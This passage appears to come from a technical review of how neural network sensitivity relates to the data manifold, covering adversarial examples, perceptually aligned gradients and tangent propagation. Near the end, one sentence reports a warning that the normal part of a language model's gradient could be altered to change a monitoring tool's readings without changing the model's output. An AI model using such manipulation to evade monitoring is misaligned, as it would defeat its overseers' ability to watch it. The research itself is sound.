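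The surviving directions depended much more on the images than on the labels. They overlapped strongly between different random initializations, and also when the labels were shuffled. The surviving directions almost disappeared when the network trained on white noise, which varies in every direction. The frozen-weights argument predicts this, but it probably doesn't explain all the surviving directions. Each input direction without variance freezes 64 first-layer weights, one per hidden unit, so explaining 3,000 surviving directions would take about 47 of the 64 input directions. Many of those 47 presumably have low variance rather than none, and other parameters may have little effect on the network's outputs for the training images for different reasons.

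Larger networks also seem to move in few directions during training. On CIFAR-10, the predictions of networks with different architectures and training methods move through much the same low-dimensional set. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes this to the task's low dimensionality, since linear networks produce a similar set. Networks can therefore make very similar predictions on the data while differing in the parameters that the data doesn't constrain.

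### Curved manifolds, convolutions and language models

A direction that is normal to a curved manifold at one data point may be tangent to it at another, whereas a flat subspace has the same normal directions everywhere. For example, data points on a circle around the origin span the whole plane, so training updates can change a first-layer weight vector in any direction. If a linear model has to output x₁ on the circle, gradient descent takes its weights to (1, 0) from any starting point. At the data point (1, 0), the model's slope is then entirely normal to the circle, and none of it comes from the initialization because fitting the other points has determined it.

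A more flexible model could still add a multiple of r² − 1, so the data alone do not determine the normal slope. But the slope now depends on the architecture and training method too, and it need not stay near its initial value. Melamed and colleagues leave curved manifolds as an open problem. We can also conclude little from the frozen-weights argument about the many normal directions at an MNIST digit that lie inside the high-variance subspace.

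The argument is also weaker for convolutional networks. The weights of a first-layer filter stay frozen in some direction only if no patch of any training image varies in that direction. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with about 1,000 patches each, so the weights are unlikely to stay exactly frozen. The filter may still be slow to learn low-variance patterns, such as fine checkerboards.

Evidence from language models also suggests that the normal part of the Jacobian is not purely random. Mackey and colleagues found that it is highly informative at internal activations, which noise left over from initialization would not be. The layers that produce those activations also change throughout training, so a direction in which the activations don't vary at the end of training may have had plenty of variance earlier.

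## Do adversarial examples come from leaving the data manifold?

Almost any small change to an image takes it off the data manifold, because nearly all directions in pixel space are normal to the manifold. So even if adversarial examples lie off the manifold, that may not be why the network fails. Researchers disagree about whether leaving the manifold causes the failure.

### Decision boundaries close to the data

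Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to networks being too linear, which lets many tiny pixel changes add up to a large change in the output. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that linear models don't have this weakness on every kind of image. They attribute the examples to a decision boundary whose tilt brings it close to the data. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) describes the tilt as running along directions in which the data vary little.

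For example, suppose all data lie on the horizontal axis of a plane, with one class to the right of x₁ = 1 and the other to the left of x₁ = −1. The vertical boundary x₁ = 0 separates them, and the point (1, 0) is a distance of 1 from it. The tilted boundary x₁ + 10x₂ = 0 classifies the data equally well but passes within 0.10 of that point. The shortest step across it is almost vertical, and the data never vary vertically. Tanay and Griffin found that weak regularization lets a linear classifier overfit by tilting its boundary in this way. Strong regularization pushes it towards choosing the class with the nearer mean, which minimizes the tilt.

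Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) emphasises codimension, the difference between the dimension of the input space and that of the manifold. The points within a small distance of the manifold form a tube with the same dimension as the input space, however few dimensions the manifold has. A classifier can be right everywhere on the manifold and wrong in much of the tube, and a higher codimension gives more directions off the manifold in which to find errors. The paper also reports that some learning algorithms are less sensitive to codimension than others.

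Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) give the most detailed off-manifold account in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. They picture the data manifold as a horizontal sheet with images of cats and guacamole scattered across it. Early in training, the decision boundary moves close to the whole sheet. It then develops shallow dimples, passing just below each cat and just above each guacamole, so the network classifies points above the boundary as cats. A small vertical step is therefore enough to change a cat's classification to guacamole, and the step looks like noise because it does not point towards any real guacamole image.

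In the dimpled manifold model, the dimples are shallow because a steep vertical slope makes training easier. If the network has to reach a logit difference of 5 at a cat image and the vertical slope is 50, the boundary only has to pass 0.1 units below the image. With a slope of 5, it would have to pass 1 unit below and then bend sharply to get above a neighbouring guacamole image.

In networks with two or three inputs, Shamir and colleagues watched the decision boundary move towards the data and then bend around it. In a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, they measured the average distance from test images to the boundary, which dropped within a few epochs and then stopped falling. But this distance was already small before training, because a random boundary in high dimensions tends to pass close to any given point. The drop is therefore weak evidence for a separate clinging phase, in which the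 boundary moves towards the data before bending around it.

### Errors on the manifold

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) argue that adversarial examples can be ordinary but rare errors within the data distribution. Their paper, *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, is better known as *Adversarial Spheres*, after its dataset. One class lies on a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, and the other lies on a concentric sphere of radius 1.3. The manifold is known exactly, so they could search for errors on it by keeping each point's distance from the centre fixed.

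They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million random test points. The search still found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

A theorem explains how errors can be so rare and yet so close. For a given error rate μ, the average distance to the nearest error is greatest when the errors fill a cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut. One coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere in n dimensions is approximately Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√n. A cap that covers a fraction μ of the sphere therefore starts at a height of about

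Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. Most points lie near height zero, so this is also roughly their average distance to the cap. In 500 dimensions, it is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and only 0.23 for one in ten million.

These errors can be avoided, however. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network with quadratic units, whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid, and it learned a perfect boundary when given unlimited training data. When trained on a million examples, it again made no errors on 20 million random points, but its boundary was misplaced along at least 325 of its 500 axes.

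The theorem's bound depends on the dimension of the data manifold, which here is only one less than that of the input space. In 20 dimensions, a 1% error rate would allow an average distance to the nearest error of about 0.5. The argument is therefore much weaker for handwritten digits than for the densely textured photographs whose local dimension Guth and colleagues found to be close to the maximum.

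### Predictive features that people do not notice

In 2019, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed that adversarial perturbations change real evidence about the class that people cannot see. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a function φ that assigns a score to each class. A feature is ρ-useful if its average score for the correct class is at least ρ, and γ-robustly useful if that average is still at least γ after the worst allowed perturbation of every input. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary data but not robustly useful.

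Suppose every cat photograph contains a faint checkerboard that shifts each of 784 pixels by 0.01 up or down, and every dog photograph contains the negative of that pattern. Multiplying each pixel's shift by the sign of the cat pattern at that pixel, then summing, gives 7.84 for cats and −7.84 for dogs. The pattern is practically invisible but predicts the class perfectly, and changing each pixel by 0.02 can turn the cat pattern into the dog pattern.

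A cat with the dog checkerboard never occurs in the data, so adding the checkerboard to a cat image moves it off the manifold, even though the checkerboard carries information about the label. The features account and the off-manifold account are therefore compatible. Shamir and colleagues also regard them as complementary, and associate non-robust features with off-manifold directions. Gilmer and colleagues, however, found adversarial errors on the manifold, at altered points that could still occur in the data.

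*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the features account to medical data. In this paper, a feature is non-robust if a tiny perturbation makes it indicate a different class.

### Tests on known manifolds

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) generated images of the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts, varying their position, shear, scale and rotation. Because they knew the generator, they could find the point on the manifold closest to each adversarial example. That point was almost always the original image, so the perturbations were nearly perpendicular to the manifold.

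Perpendicularity to the manifold is weak evidence that adversarial examples come from leaving it. With the font and letter fixed, the manifold has about six dimensions, so a random perturbation of the 784 pixels would also typically have over 99% of its length perpendicular to the manifold.

In their second, more informative test, they searched for errors by changing the generator's inputs instead of the pixels, counting only cases in which the true letter stayed the same. They found such on-manifold adversarial examples, but these were harder to find than unrestricted ones. As they increased the number of training images from 250 to 40,000, the success rate of this search fell along with the ordinary test error, but the success rate of unrestricted perturbations hardly changed. On-manifold adversarial examples thus behaved like ordinary test errors, while the unrestricted ones had a different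 cause. Stutz and colleagues found a similar pattern on real images of handwriting and clothing, where they had to approximate the manifold.

*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) took this approach much further. The network had to decide whether curves in generated 60-by-60-pixel drawings crossed themselves. Each drawing depends only on the coordinates of 100 points, so the manifold has at most 200 dimensions in a 3,600-dimensional space. The generator could recompute the correct label after any change to the curve.

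The table gives the accuracy of two networks under two kinds of perturbation. One is a ResNet-34 trained on 66 million drawings, and the other was trained on drawings with random pixel noise.

| Training | Perturbation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 98.75% |
| Ordinary | Pixels, length 0.15 | 12.86% |
| Ordinary | Curve only, most harmful size | 94.8% |
| With pixel noise | Pixels, length 0.15 | 92.84% |

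The reported reduction of over 90% is in the share of drawings that the network misclassified under attack. That share was 87% for pixel perturbations, 5% for changes to the curve, and 7% for pixel perturbations against the network trained with noise.

Steps in the generator's inputs and steps in pixel space have different units, so the first two of those shares were not measured with perturbations of equal size. But small steps don't explain why the curve changes did so little harm, because Kindermans and Staats tried nine sizes, the largest 64 times the most harmful one, and larger changes often made a curve easier to classify.

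Comparing the two networks avoids the problem of units because the pixel perturbations had the same length. The noise had a typical length of 4.8, so it covered the region that the perturbations reached. Kindermans and Staats describe this as inflating the manifold. However, training with noise also makes a network less sensitive overall, and the off-manifold part of the perturbation still caused most of the remaining damage.

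The remaining on-manifold errors were mostly on hard cases. About 6% of all drawings were within the smallest measured distance of the true class boundary, compared with 53% of the drawings that the network misclassified without perturbation. For on-manifold adversarial errors, the share was between these two. Pixel perturbations caused errors in the ordinary network at all levels of difficulty, including on drawings with an obvious crossing.

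These drawings probably contain few of the hidden cues that the features account requires, because the label depends only on whether the curve crosses itself. If so, unconstrained behaviour off the manifold can alone produce large numbers of adversarial examples. Kindermans and Staats don't conclude that this explains adversarial examples in photographs. In earlier work, noise training had protected CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks much less, and even Kindermans and Staats's own networks needed far more data than ImageNet contains.

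### Are perturbations of real images unusually perpendicular?

Shamir and colleagues used autoencoders to estimate the tangent directions at real images, then divided the length of each adversarial perturbation by the length of its component along those directions. For a perturbation in a random direction, this ratio would be about √(n/k), where n is the number of pixel values and k is the number of tangent directions. They also measured how much longer an adversarial perturbation had to be when restricted to the tangent directions.

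| Dataset | Chance ratio | Measured ratio | Tangent-only length, relative to unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 times |
| ImageNet | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 times |

Only the CIFAR-10 perturbations were more perpendicular than chance. The MNIST perturbations were much less perpendicular, which Shamir and colleagues suggest may be because a linear classifier is enough for MNIST. They also point out that any ratio above √2 means an angle of more than 45 degrees from the manifold, but random noise would also exceed that angle.

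The last column mostly repeats the ratio, so it adds little separate evidence. If a network is roughly linear near an image, the shortest adversarial perturbation follows the gradient. A perturbation restricted to tangent directions must then be longer by a factor equal to the gradient's length divided by the length of its tangent part. For a randomly oriented gradient, this factor would be 7.0, 4.9 and 6.5. The perturbations on real images therefore leave the estimated manifold mainly because most directions do, and there is little sign that training produced a preference for normal directions.

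The estimated manifolds are also too crude to show whether a particular altered image is off the real manifold. The average CIFAR-10 image was 7.9 away from its reconstruction by the autoencoder, while the average adversarial perturbation had a length of about 0.3. The original images were therefore much farther from the estimated manifold than the perturbations moved them. The autoencoder can still provide approximate tangent directions.

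*GeoDetect* (2026) tests the idea inside CLIP, a model that maps images and text to vectors in a shared space. The vectors of adversarial images had more of their squared length in directions that are rare for ordinary images. This is evidence that the perturbations push CLIP's internal vectors off their usual manifold, but a pixel change in any direction, including one along the data manifold, can produce such a shift.

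### Transfer between networks

Adversarial perturbations found on one network often fool others. They should rarely do so if they depended only on the weights left over from random initialization, as described by Melamed and colleagues, because those weights differ between networks. Perturbations that alter features predictive of the label should transfer more often, since other networks trained on the same task should respond to those features too.

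Ilyas and colleagues tested directly for label information. They altered training images so that a network misclassified them, then relabeled each image with that wrong class, so the images looked mislabeled to a person. A second network trained only on this dataset still did well on unaltered, correctly labeled test images. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, including a version in which each class always got the label of the next class, which made the visible content systematically misleading. The second network again performed well above chance.

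Shamir and colleagues offer a geometric explanation without such features. They propose that altering a cat image moves it from just above the first network's boundary to just below it, and altering a guacamole image moves it the other way. In this account, the second network fits the altered images with their new labels, so its boundary must pass above the altered cats and below the altered guacamoles. Its boundary is therefore close to the first network's, and the original cats fall on the correct side.

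That explains how the second network could inherit a boundary from the first, but not why perturbations transfer between networks trained separately on ordinary images. One network might put cats above the boundary and another below it, and a real image manifold has thousands of normal directions to choose from. Shamir and colleagues call transfer the main open problem for their model, and hope the shared shape of the image manifold will help explain it.

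Some adversarial examples do not transfer. Nakkiran constructed such examples in a 2019 reply to Ilyas and colleagues, and a network trained on them with their wrong labels did not learn to classify ordinary images. Crawford and colleagues reproduced this result too, and measured how common non-transferring examples are in a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10.

They trained four more copies of the network from different random starting weights. For each successful perturbation, they measured how much it changed the copies' average prediction, then divided that change by the typical difference in prediction between real images of the two classes involved. A value near 0 means the perturbation hardly changed the copies' prediction, and a value of 1 means it changed the prediction as much as switching to an image of the other class would.

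With pixel changes of at most 1/255, between 23% and 64% of successful perturbations hardly affected the copies, depending on whether the cutoff was 0.01 or 0.10. At 8/255, the share was at most 0.2%. Very small perturbations therefore often rely on quirks of one network, while larger ones nearly always affect something the networks have in common. Larger perturbations could also rely on one network's quirks, so the 0.2% figure doesn't show that affecting the shared part was necessary to fool the original network.

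Two further results suggest that these are separate weaknesses. Crawford and colleagues altered the perturbed images with the same random crops, rotations and colour changes used in training. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95% of the time, but 86% of those built not to transfer went back to the correct one. They also trained a network with sharpness-aware minimization, which keeps the loss low under small changes to the weights. At 1/255 and the stricter cutoff, this cut the share of non-transferring perturbations from 23% to 0.5%, but the average length of perturbation needed to change the shared features stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 in an adversarially trained network.

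Transfer is evidence that random leftover weights are not the main reason the larger perturbations succeed. But it is not evidence that those perturbations stay on the manifold, because the networks could all have learned the same faint normal-direction cues, as in the checkerboard example and in Haldar and colleagues' theory. Another objection to the features account, from a 2023 critique described in *Natural Jammers* (2026), is that non-robust features are useful only for supervised training, and not for other ways of learning from the same images.

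Another possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so that the features interfere with each other. In the small networks of *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), adversarial vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that superposition is a major cause. This explanation is compatible with adversarial examples both on and off the data manifold.

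### How much of input space each class occupies

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* argues that leaving the data manifold does not fully explain adversarial examples, because they also exist on the manifold. It proposes that the region of images a network confidently assigns to each class is so large that every image is close to all of these regions. The paper samples a region by changing random noise until the network assigns the class a probability above 0.9, then measures how many dimensions the samples spread over.

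A standard CIFAR-10 classifier had regions of about 3,060 dimensions out of 3,072, while real images of a class spread over about 10 by the same measure. Most of the samples looked like noise. The most robust of the 18 networks tested had regions of about 250 dimensions, and a few samples from their smallest regions were recognisable animals.

The sampling method may account for part of this. Random noise already spreads over all 3,072 dimensions, so if a tiny change to the noise is enough to make a network confident, the resulting samples will spread over all of them too. The high measured dimension would then partly reflect the short distance from noise. The paper also found similar, slightly shorter distances when starting from natural images, so the closeness is not limited to noise. But almost all of each region lies far from any real image, so the region's overall dimension does not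 determine which directions from a photograph lead into it.

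## Why do the input gradients of robust networks look like the data?

The gradient of one class's logit with respect to the input has an entry for every pixel, so we can display it as an image. This image looks like noise for a standard classifier, but shows the outlines of the object for an adversarially trained one.

*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) measures the difference for Swin transformers, a type of large image classifier, trained on ImageNet. It correlates the logarithm of the gradient's size at each pixel with the logarithm of the image's edge strength there. The average correlation was −0.45 for the standard network and +0.56 for the adversarially trained one. The standard network's gradient therefore tended to be larger in the flat parts of the image.

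Tsipras and colleagues first reported the effect. In 2019, Santurkar and colleagues used it to generate images by repeatedly changing the pixels to raise one class's score. With a standard network, this produces a grainy version of the starting image, but with an adversarially trained one, it produces an image that resembles the target class. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton found the same effect with randomized smoothing, which averages a network's predictions over many noisy copies of the input (*Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, 2019). This suggested that the effect, which they named perceptually aligned gradients, is a general property of robust classifiers.

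### Off-manifold robustness

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain the effect by how robust networks respond to changes that leave the data manifold. Let u be Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each input, and let P_N u be its normal part. A network output f is off-manifold robust to degree ρ if

E[(f(x + P_N u) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²] ≤ ρ.

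The noise formula for the Jacobian norm gives a denominator of approximately σ²‖g‖² for small noise, where g is the gradient of f at x. The numerator is σ²‖P_N g‖², because normal noise changes f only through the normal part of the gradient. The ratio is therefore ‖P_N g‖²/‖g‖², the normal share of the squared gradient norm. A network has low relative sensitivity to normal noise exactly when its gradient lies mostly in the tangent space.

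In the earlier example, where the gradient on the unit circle is (4, 3), the normal share is 64%. If training reduces the normal slope from 4 to 0.5 and leaves the tangent slope at 3, the normal share falls below 3%.

The theorem describes one quantity in two ways, so it does not explain why robust training should reduce slopes normal to the data manifold more than slopes tangent to it. Adversarial training, gradient penalties and added noise all treat every direction alike.

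Srinivas and colleagues' main argument is that the classification loss does not treat every direction alike. With a gradient penalty of strength λ, the training objective splits into

loss + λ‖P_T g‖² + λ‖P_N g‖².

Reducing the tangent part of the gradient makes the labels harder to fit, because the output has to vary along the data, but reducing the normal part does not if the labels do not depend on the normal direction. In the earlier linear model, with data on the horizontal axis and a target of 2x₁, ordinary training ended with slopes (2, 0.8). If x₁ has a mean square of 1, adding a penalty λ(w₁² + w₂²) to the squared error moves the optimum to (2/(1 + λ), 0). With λ = 0.1 the slopes are (1.82, 0), so the normal slope is zero and the fit is still good. With λ = 9 they are (0.2, 0), and the output barely changes with the input.

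They say openly that they have no rigorous proof for deep networks.

### The Bayes-optimal classifier and the signal manifold

Srinivas and colleagues also argue that an ideal classifier would have tangent gradients. The Bayes-optimal classifier is the one that knows the true distribution of each class. If the classes are equally common, it assigns class i the probability p(x | i)/Σⱼ p(x | j). Write sᵢ for the score of class i, which is the gradient of log p(x | i) with respect to the input. The score points in the direction in which x most quickly becomes a more typical member of the class. Differentiating the logarithm of the class probability gives

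∇ log p(i | x) = sᵢ − Σⱼ p(j | x) sⱼ.

If every score is tangent to the data manifold, so is this combination of them.

A score is defined only where the data have a density in the full input space, and data that lie exactly on a thin surface do not have one. Srinivas and colleagues therefore spread the data slightly, as a denoising autoencoder does. The scores then also have a part normal to the surface, because density falls with distance from it. Bordt and colleagues show in an appendix why this part need not matter. If the density falls off in the same way for every class, the normal part is the same in each score and cancels in the subtraction that gives the classifier's gradient. For example, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05 around a flat surface, the normal slope at a point 0.1 away is −40 in every class's score but zero in the classifier's gradient.

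The cancellation requires the classes to share a surface, so it fails in the earlier example of two classes on separate horizontal lines. If the lines are 1 apart, with vertical noise of standard deviation 0.1 and the same distribution along both lines, the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities has a vertical slope of 1/0.1² = 100 and a horizontal slope of zero. The training argument fails here too, because a network without the vertical slope could not classify the points. Neither argument fully applies if real classes lie on separate surfaces.

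A gradient that is tangent to the data manifold may still not show the object in the image. For example, brightening the sky behind a dog moves the image along the manifold but is irrelevant to the label. Srinivas and colleagues therefore use a mask to split each image into a signal, which carries information about the class, and a distractor, whose distribution is the same for every class. The mask keeps as few pixels as possible for the signal. The distractor contributes the same term to every class's score, so that term cancels and the Bayes-optimal gradient is zero on the distractor pixels. The rest of the gradient is tangent to a smaller set of variations, which they call the signal manifold. They hypothesise that gradients look meaningful to people exactly when they lie on this manifold.

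To test this, they placed a letter A above or below each MNIST digit as a distractor, then added noise to either the digit or the letter. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and this relative difference was much larger in an adversarially trained network.

Many datasets do not separate cleanly into signal and distractor. Ordinary MNIST images have no distractor, and in a dataset with many varied classes, the background usually contains some information about the label.

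### Three regimes of robustness

Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 using four methods, each at several strengths: a gradient penalty, Gaussian noise added to the images (as in training for randomized smoothing), a penalty on how much such noise changes the output, and adversarial perturbations. They used an autoencoder with a 128-number code to find the tangent directions, then measured how much the output changed after random tangent and normal steps of a fixed size.

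They also compared each network's gradients with an estimate of the score from a diffusion model, an image generator built around a denoiser. The score of the noisy data is (D(x) − x)/σ², where D(x) is the denoiser's best estimate of the clean image given the noisy image x, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. For standard Gaussian data in one dimension with σ = 0.5, the best estimate at x = 2 is 1.6, so the formula gives (1.6 − 2)/0.25 = −1.6, which is the exact score. They measured similarity with LPIPS, which compares the activations that two images produce in an older classifier and matches human judgements of similarity well.

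The different training methods gave the same pattern.

| Regime | Response to normal steps | Response to tangent steps | Accuracy | Similarity to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | Larger than to tangent steps | Roughly constant | High | Low |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Smaller than to tangent steps | Roughly constant | High | Highest |
| Excessive robustness | Small | Falling | Falls steeply | Declining |

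In adversarially trained ImageNet networks, the input gradients also became more similar to the score as robustness increased. When networks were trained to be excessively robust on a reduced-size version of ImageNet, both accuracy and similarity to the score declined. The paper concludes that robustness benchmarks should distinguish changes normal to the data manifold from changes tangent to it, and that a network should not be more robust than the Bayes-optimal classifier.

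The crossover between the first two regimes is weaker evidence for tangent gradients than it looks. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values, so with 128 tangent directions there are 2,944 normal ones. If small random tangent and normal steps of equal length have equal effects, 96% of the squared gradient norm is still normal. For half of it to be tangent, the response to a normal step must be about a fifth of the response to a tangent step. The direction of the trend supports the explanation, but the gradient can still be mostly normal after the crossover.

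LPIPS is also a loose test because it compares how two images look, not the angle between two vectors. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that the score is only a stand-in for the Bayes-optimal gradient. The score includes the background, which the Bayes-optimal gradient should leave out.

### Do explanations improve in the tangent space?

People use input gradients to explain a prediction by highlighting the pixels that matter to it. Bordt and colleagues proposed that these feature attributions are more structured and explanatory the more they lie in the tangent space, which they call the manifold hypothesis for attributions. They tested this on images produced by autoencoders, as they did when measuring the tangent share.

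Three methods derived from the plain gradient were better aligned than the plain gradient itself on all six datasets, which included chest X-rays and photographs of retinas. Input × Gradient multiplies each entry of the gradient by the pixel's value, SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and Integrated Gradients accumulates it along a path from a blank image. No single method was best on every dataset.

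On the generated digits, the tangent component averaged 0.40 of the length of Input × Gradient, compared with 0.31 for the plain gradient and 0.68 with adversarial training. Even at 0.68, over half of the squared length is normal to the manifold. Enlarging the digits to 256 by 256 pixels, which adds normal directions but no new variation, lowered every method's alignment with the manifold.

In a user study, participants saw 300 pairs of CIFAR-10 attributions and judged which better highlighted the object. They chose Input × Gradient 217 times and the plain gradient 36 times; the average tangent components were 0.43 and 0.27, respectively. But multiplying by the image puts some of the image into the attribution regardless of the network, so the preference may not be due to alignment. A better comparison used 600 random pairs, each with two attributions for the same digit. Participants found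 the better-aligned attribution more structured 315 times and the other 143 times.

A gradient can look structured without explaining the network's prediction. A random tangent vector, for example, looks structured because it is a small deformation of a digit, but it is unrelated to the network. Bordt and colleagues therefore treat alignment as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

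Forcing a network's gradients into the tangent space can also reduce accuracy. In *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, Peng, Han and colleagues (2025) estimated tangent directions for photographs of faces with the autoencoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion. Two standard face classifiers had tangent components of about 0.15 and 0.18, barely above chance. They then fine-tuned one of the classifiers with an extra objective that rewarded alignment with the tangent space. As its tangent component rose from 0.175 to 0.406, its test accuracy fell from 96.5% to 91.8%. This drop suggests that sensitivity normal to the manifold is useful for the task, but the estimated tangent directions may be wrong, or the extra objective may have disrupted training.

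### An implicit model of the data

Another explanation is that a robust classifier contains an approximate model of the data's density. We can read exp(zᵢ(x)), where zᵢ is the logit of class i, as an unnormalised density for that class. The gradient of the logit with respect to the input is then the score of this implicit density. If the density were accurate, the gradients would be the data's score and would therefore look like the data. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) describes classifiers trained explicitly as density models of this kind.

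This claim is stronger than tangent alignment because it specifies the gradient itself, not just the plane that contains it. Bordt and colleagues prove that if the data evenly fill a thin band around the manifold, an accurate implicit density gives gradients tangent to the manifold.

Ordinary training doesn't require the implicit density to be accurate. Adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the softmax cancels it. If that function is the dot product of the input with a faint checkerboard pattern, every logit's gradient gains that checkerboard. This freedom differs from the freedom to change normal slopes at the data, because it leaves predictions unchanged everywhere in input space, not only at the data.

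*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) argues that the gradients of robust classifiers resist such manipulation because the adversarial loss depends on them. This is true of the gradients of the probabilities, but not of the gradients of individual logits. A function added to every logit cancels even at perturbed images, so adversarial training on the usual loss does not constrain it. Differences between logit gradients are safer to interpret because the shared function drops out.

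On CIFAR-10, Srinivas and colleagues found that the sum of all ten logit gradients resembles the score of the images from all classes combined. The Bayes-optimal probabilities can't explain this resemblance, because they determine only the differences between logits, not the sum of their gradients. An implicit density would explain it, but so would the shared hidden layers, since every logit's gradient passes through them.

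### Architecture and the type of perturbation

Some of the noise in standard gradients comes from the network's architecture. In a minimal example from *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024), a 2×2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 moves across a uniform image two pixels at a time, so each pixel is multiplied by only one weight. The gradient of the summed output is −1 at one pixel in every block of four and 1 at the others, so it has a regular pattern even though the image is uniform. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) finds that max-pooling, which passes on only the largest value in each patch, is a major source of fine-grained noise in the gradients of ResNets.

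ReLU units also make the gradient jump between linear regions, which matters a great deal when training acts on the gradient directly. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues penalised the size of the gradient in a ResNet50 and measured its accuracy under pixel changes of up to 4/255. Replacing ReLU with GeLU, a smooth alternative, raised accuracy from 6.8% to 30.0%. With adversarial training, the same replacement raised it only from 31.6% to 32.6%.

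Architecture cannot be the whole explanation, though. The Swin transformers already have smooth units, and their gradients looked like noise after standard training and like outlines after robust training.

Input gradients also depend on the type of perturbation used in training. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) explains why robust gradients are close to zero at most pixels without assuming a data manifold. If an attacker can change every pixel by up to ε, the output of a locally linear network can change by up to ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The gradients (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) both have length 1, but this sum is 1 for the first and 1.41 for the second. Training against such attacks therefore favours gradients concentrated on a few pixels.

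Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer and a close variant of adversarial training. As the data and the network grow and the perturbations shrink at suitable rates, training approaches a Bayes-optimal classifier that minimises the average of this sum plus a measure of the network's complexity. The theorem assumes that data occur throughout the input region, so there are no normal directions to remove.

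In experiments on CIFAR-10, training against attacks that limit the change to each pixel made gradients sparser, but training against attacks that limit the total length of the change did not. Bordt and colleagues trained against the second kind of attack, and tangent alignment still improved. Sparsity and alignment are therefore separate effects, and both may contribute to a clean-looking outline.

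### Does alignment show that a network uses the right features?

Whether a feature belongs to the signal depends on the dataset. If nearly every photograph of a boat also shows water, the Bayes-optimal classifier uses the water, and its gradient highlights the water. A perfectly aligned gradient would therefore show that the network relies on features that predict the label in this dataset, which may not be the features a person would choose.

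Aligned gradients do not guarantee robustness. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports that adversarial training with very small perturbations is enough to produce aligned gradients. The resulting networks are about as accurate as standard ones but not highly robust.

Alignment between gradients and the image seems to contribute to robustness. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin transformer to concentrate its gradients on image edges, without penalising the size of the gradients or showing it any perturbed images. Its accuracy under attack was 35%, compared with zero for the standard network and 56% for the adversarially trained one. Yet its gradients followed the edges slightly more closely than those of the adversarially trained network, with a correlation of 0.61 against 0.56. A network whose gradients look more like the image is therefore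 not always more robust.

Mackey and colleagues found that the normal part of a gradient is informative in language models, so it is not necessarily noise. They also warn that someone could in principle alter this part, and thereby change a monitoring tool's readings, without changing the text the model produces.

Finally, an aligned gradient at a photograph is weak evidence of how the network behaves elsewhere. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, a network with 43% accuracy under attack still gave high confidence to unrecognisable images reached by following its gradient from random noise. The paper found the same problem in CLIP, where following the gradient produced an image that looked like noise but matched the words "a photo of a bedroom" about twice as well as natural images typically match a simple description. A meaningless string of letters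 worked just as well as a prompt. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025), by contrast, obtains varied, recognisable pictures by optimising images against models such as CLIP, so whether CLIP's gradients lead to a picture or to noise must depend partly on how the search is set up.

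## Can training control sensitivity separately along and off the manifold?

Slightly tilting a handwritten 3 moves the image along the data manifold, while adding faint noise moves it off. A digit classifier should ignore both changes. Ignoring the tilt requires small slopes in certain tangent directions, and ignoring the noise requires small slopes in normal directions. Adversarial training and gradient penalties treat every direction alike and rely on the classification loss to preserve the slopes needed for classification. Other methods target particular directions.

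Choosing those directions is risky because the output has to change somewhere between the classes. The label changes along some tangent directions if all classes share one surface, and along normal directions if each class has its own.

### Tangent propagation

Simard and colleagues start from transformations that should not affect the answer. Let s(a, x) be the input x after a transformation of size a, such as a rotation by the angle a, with s(0, x) = x. The tangent vector t is the derivative of s(a, x) with respect to a, taken at a = 0. For small a, the network's output is

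f(s(a, x)) ≈ f(x) + aJt,

where J is the input-output Jacobian. Tangent propagation therefore adds the penalty

μ‖Jt‖²

to the training loss, where μ sets its strength. If the output should instead change at a known rate k, the penalty becomes μ‖k − Jt‖².

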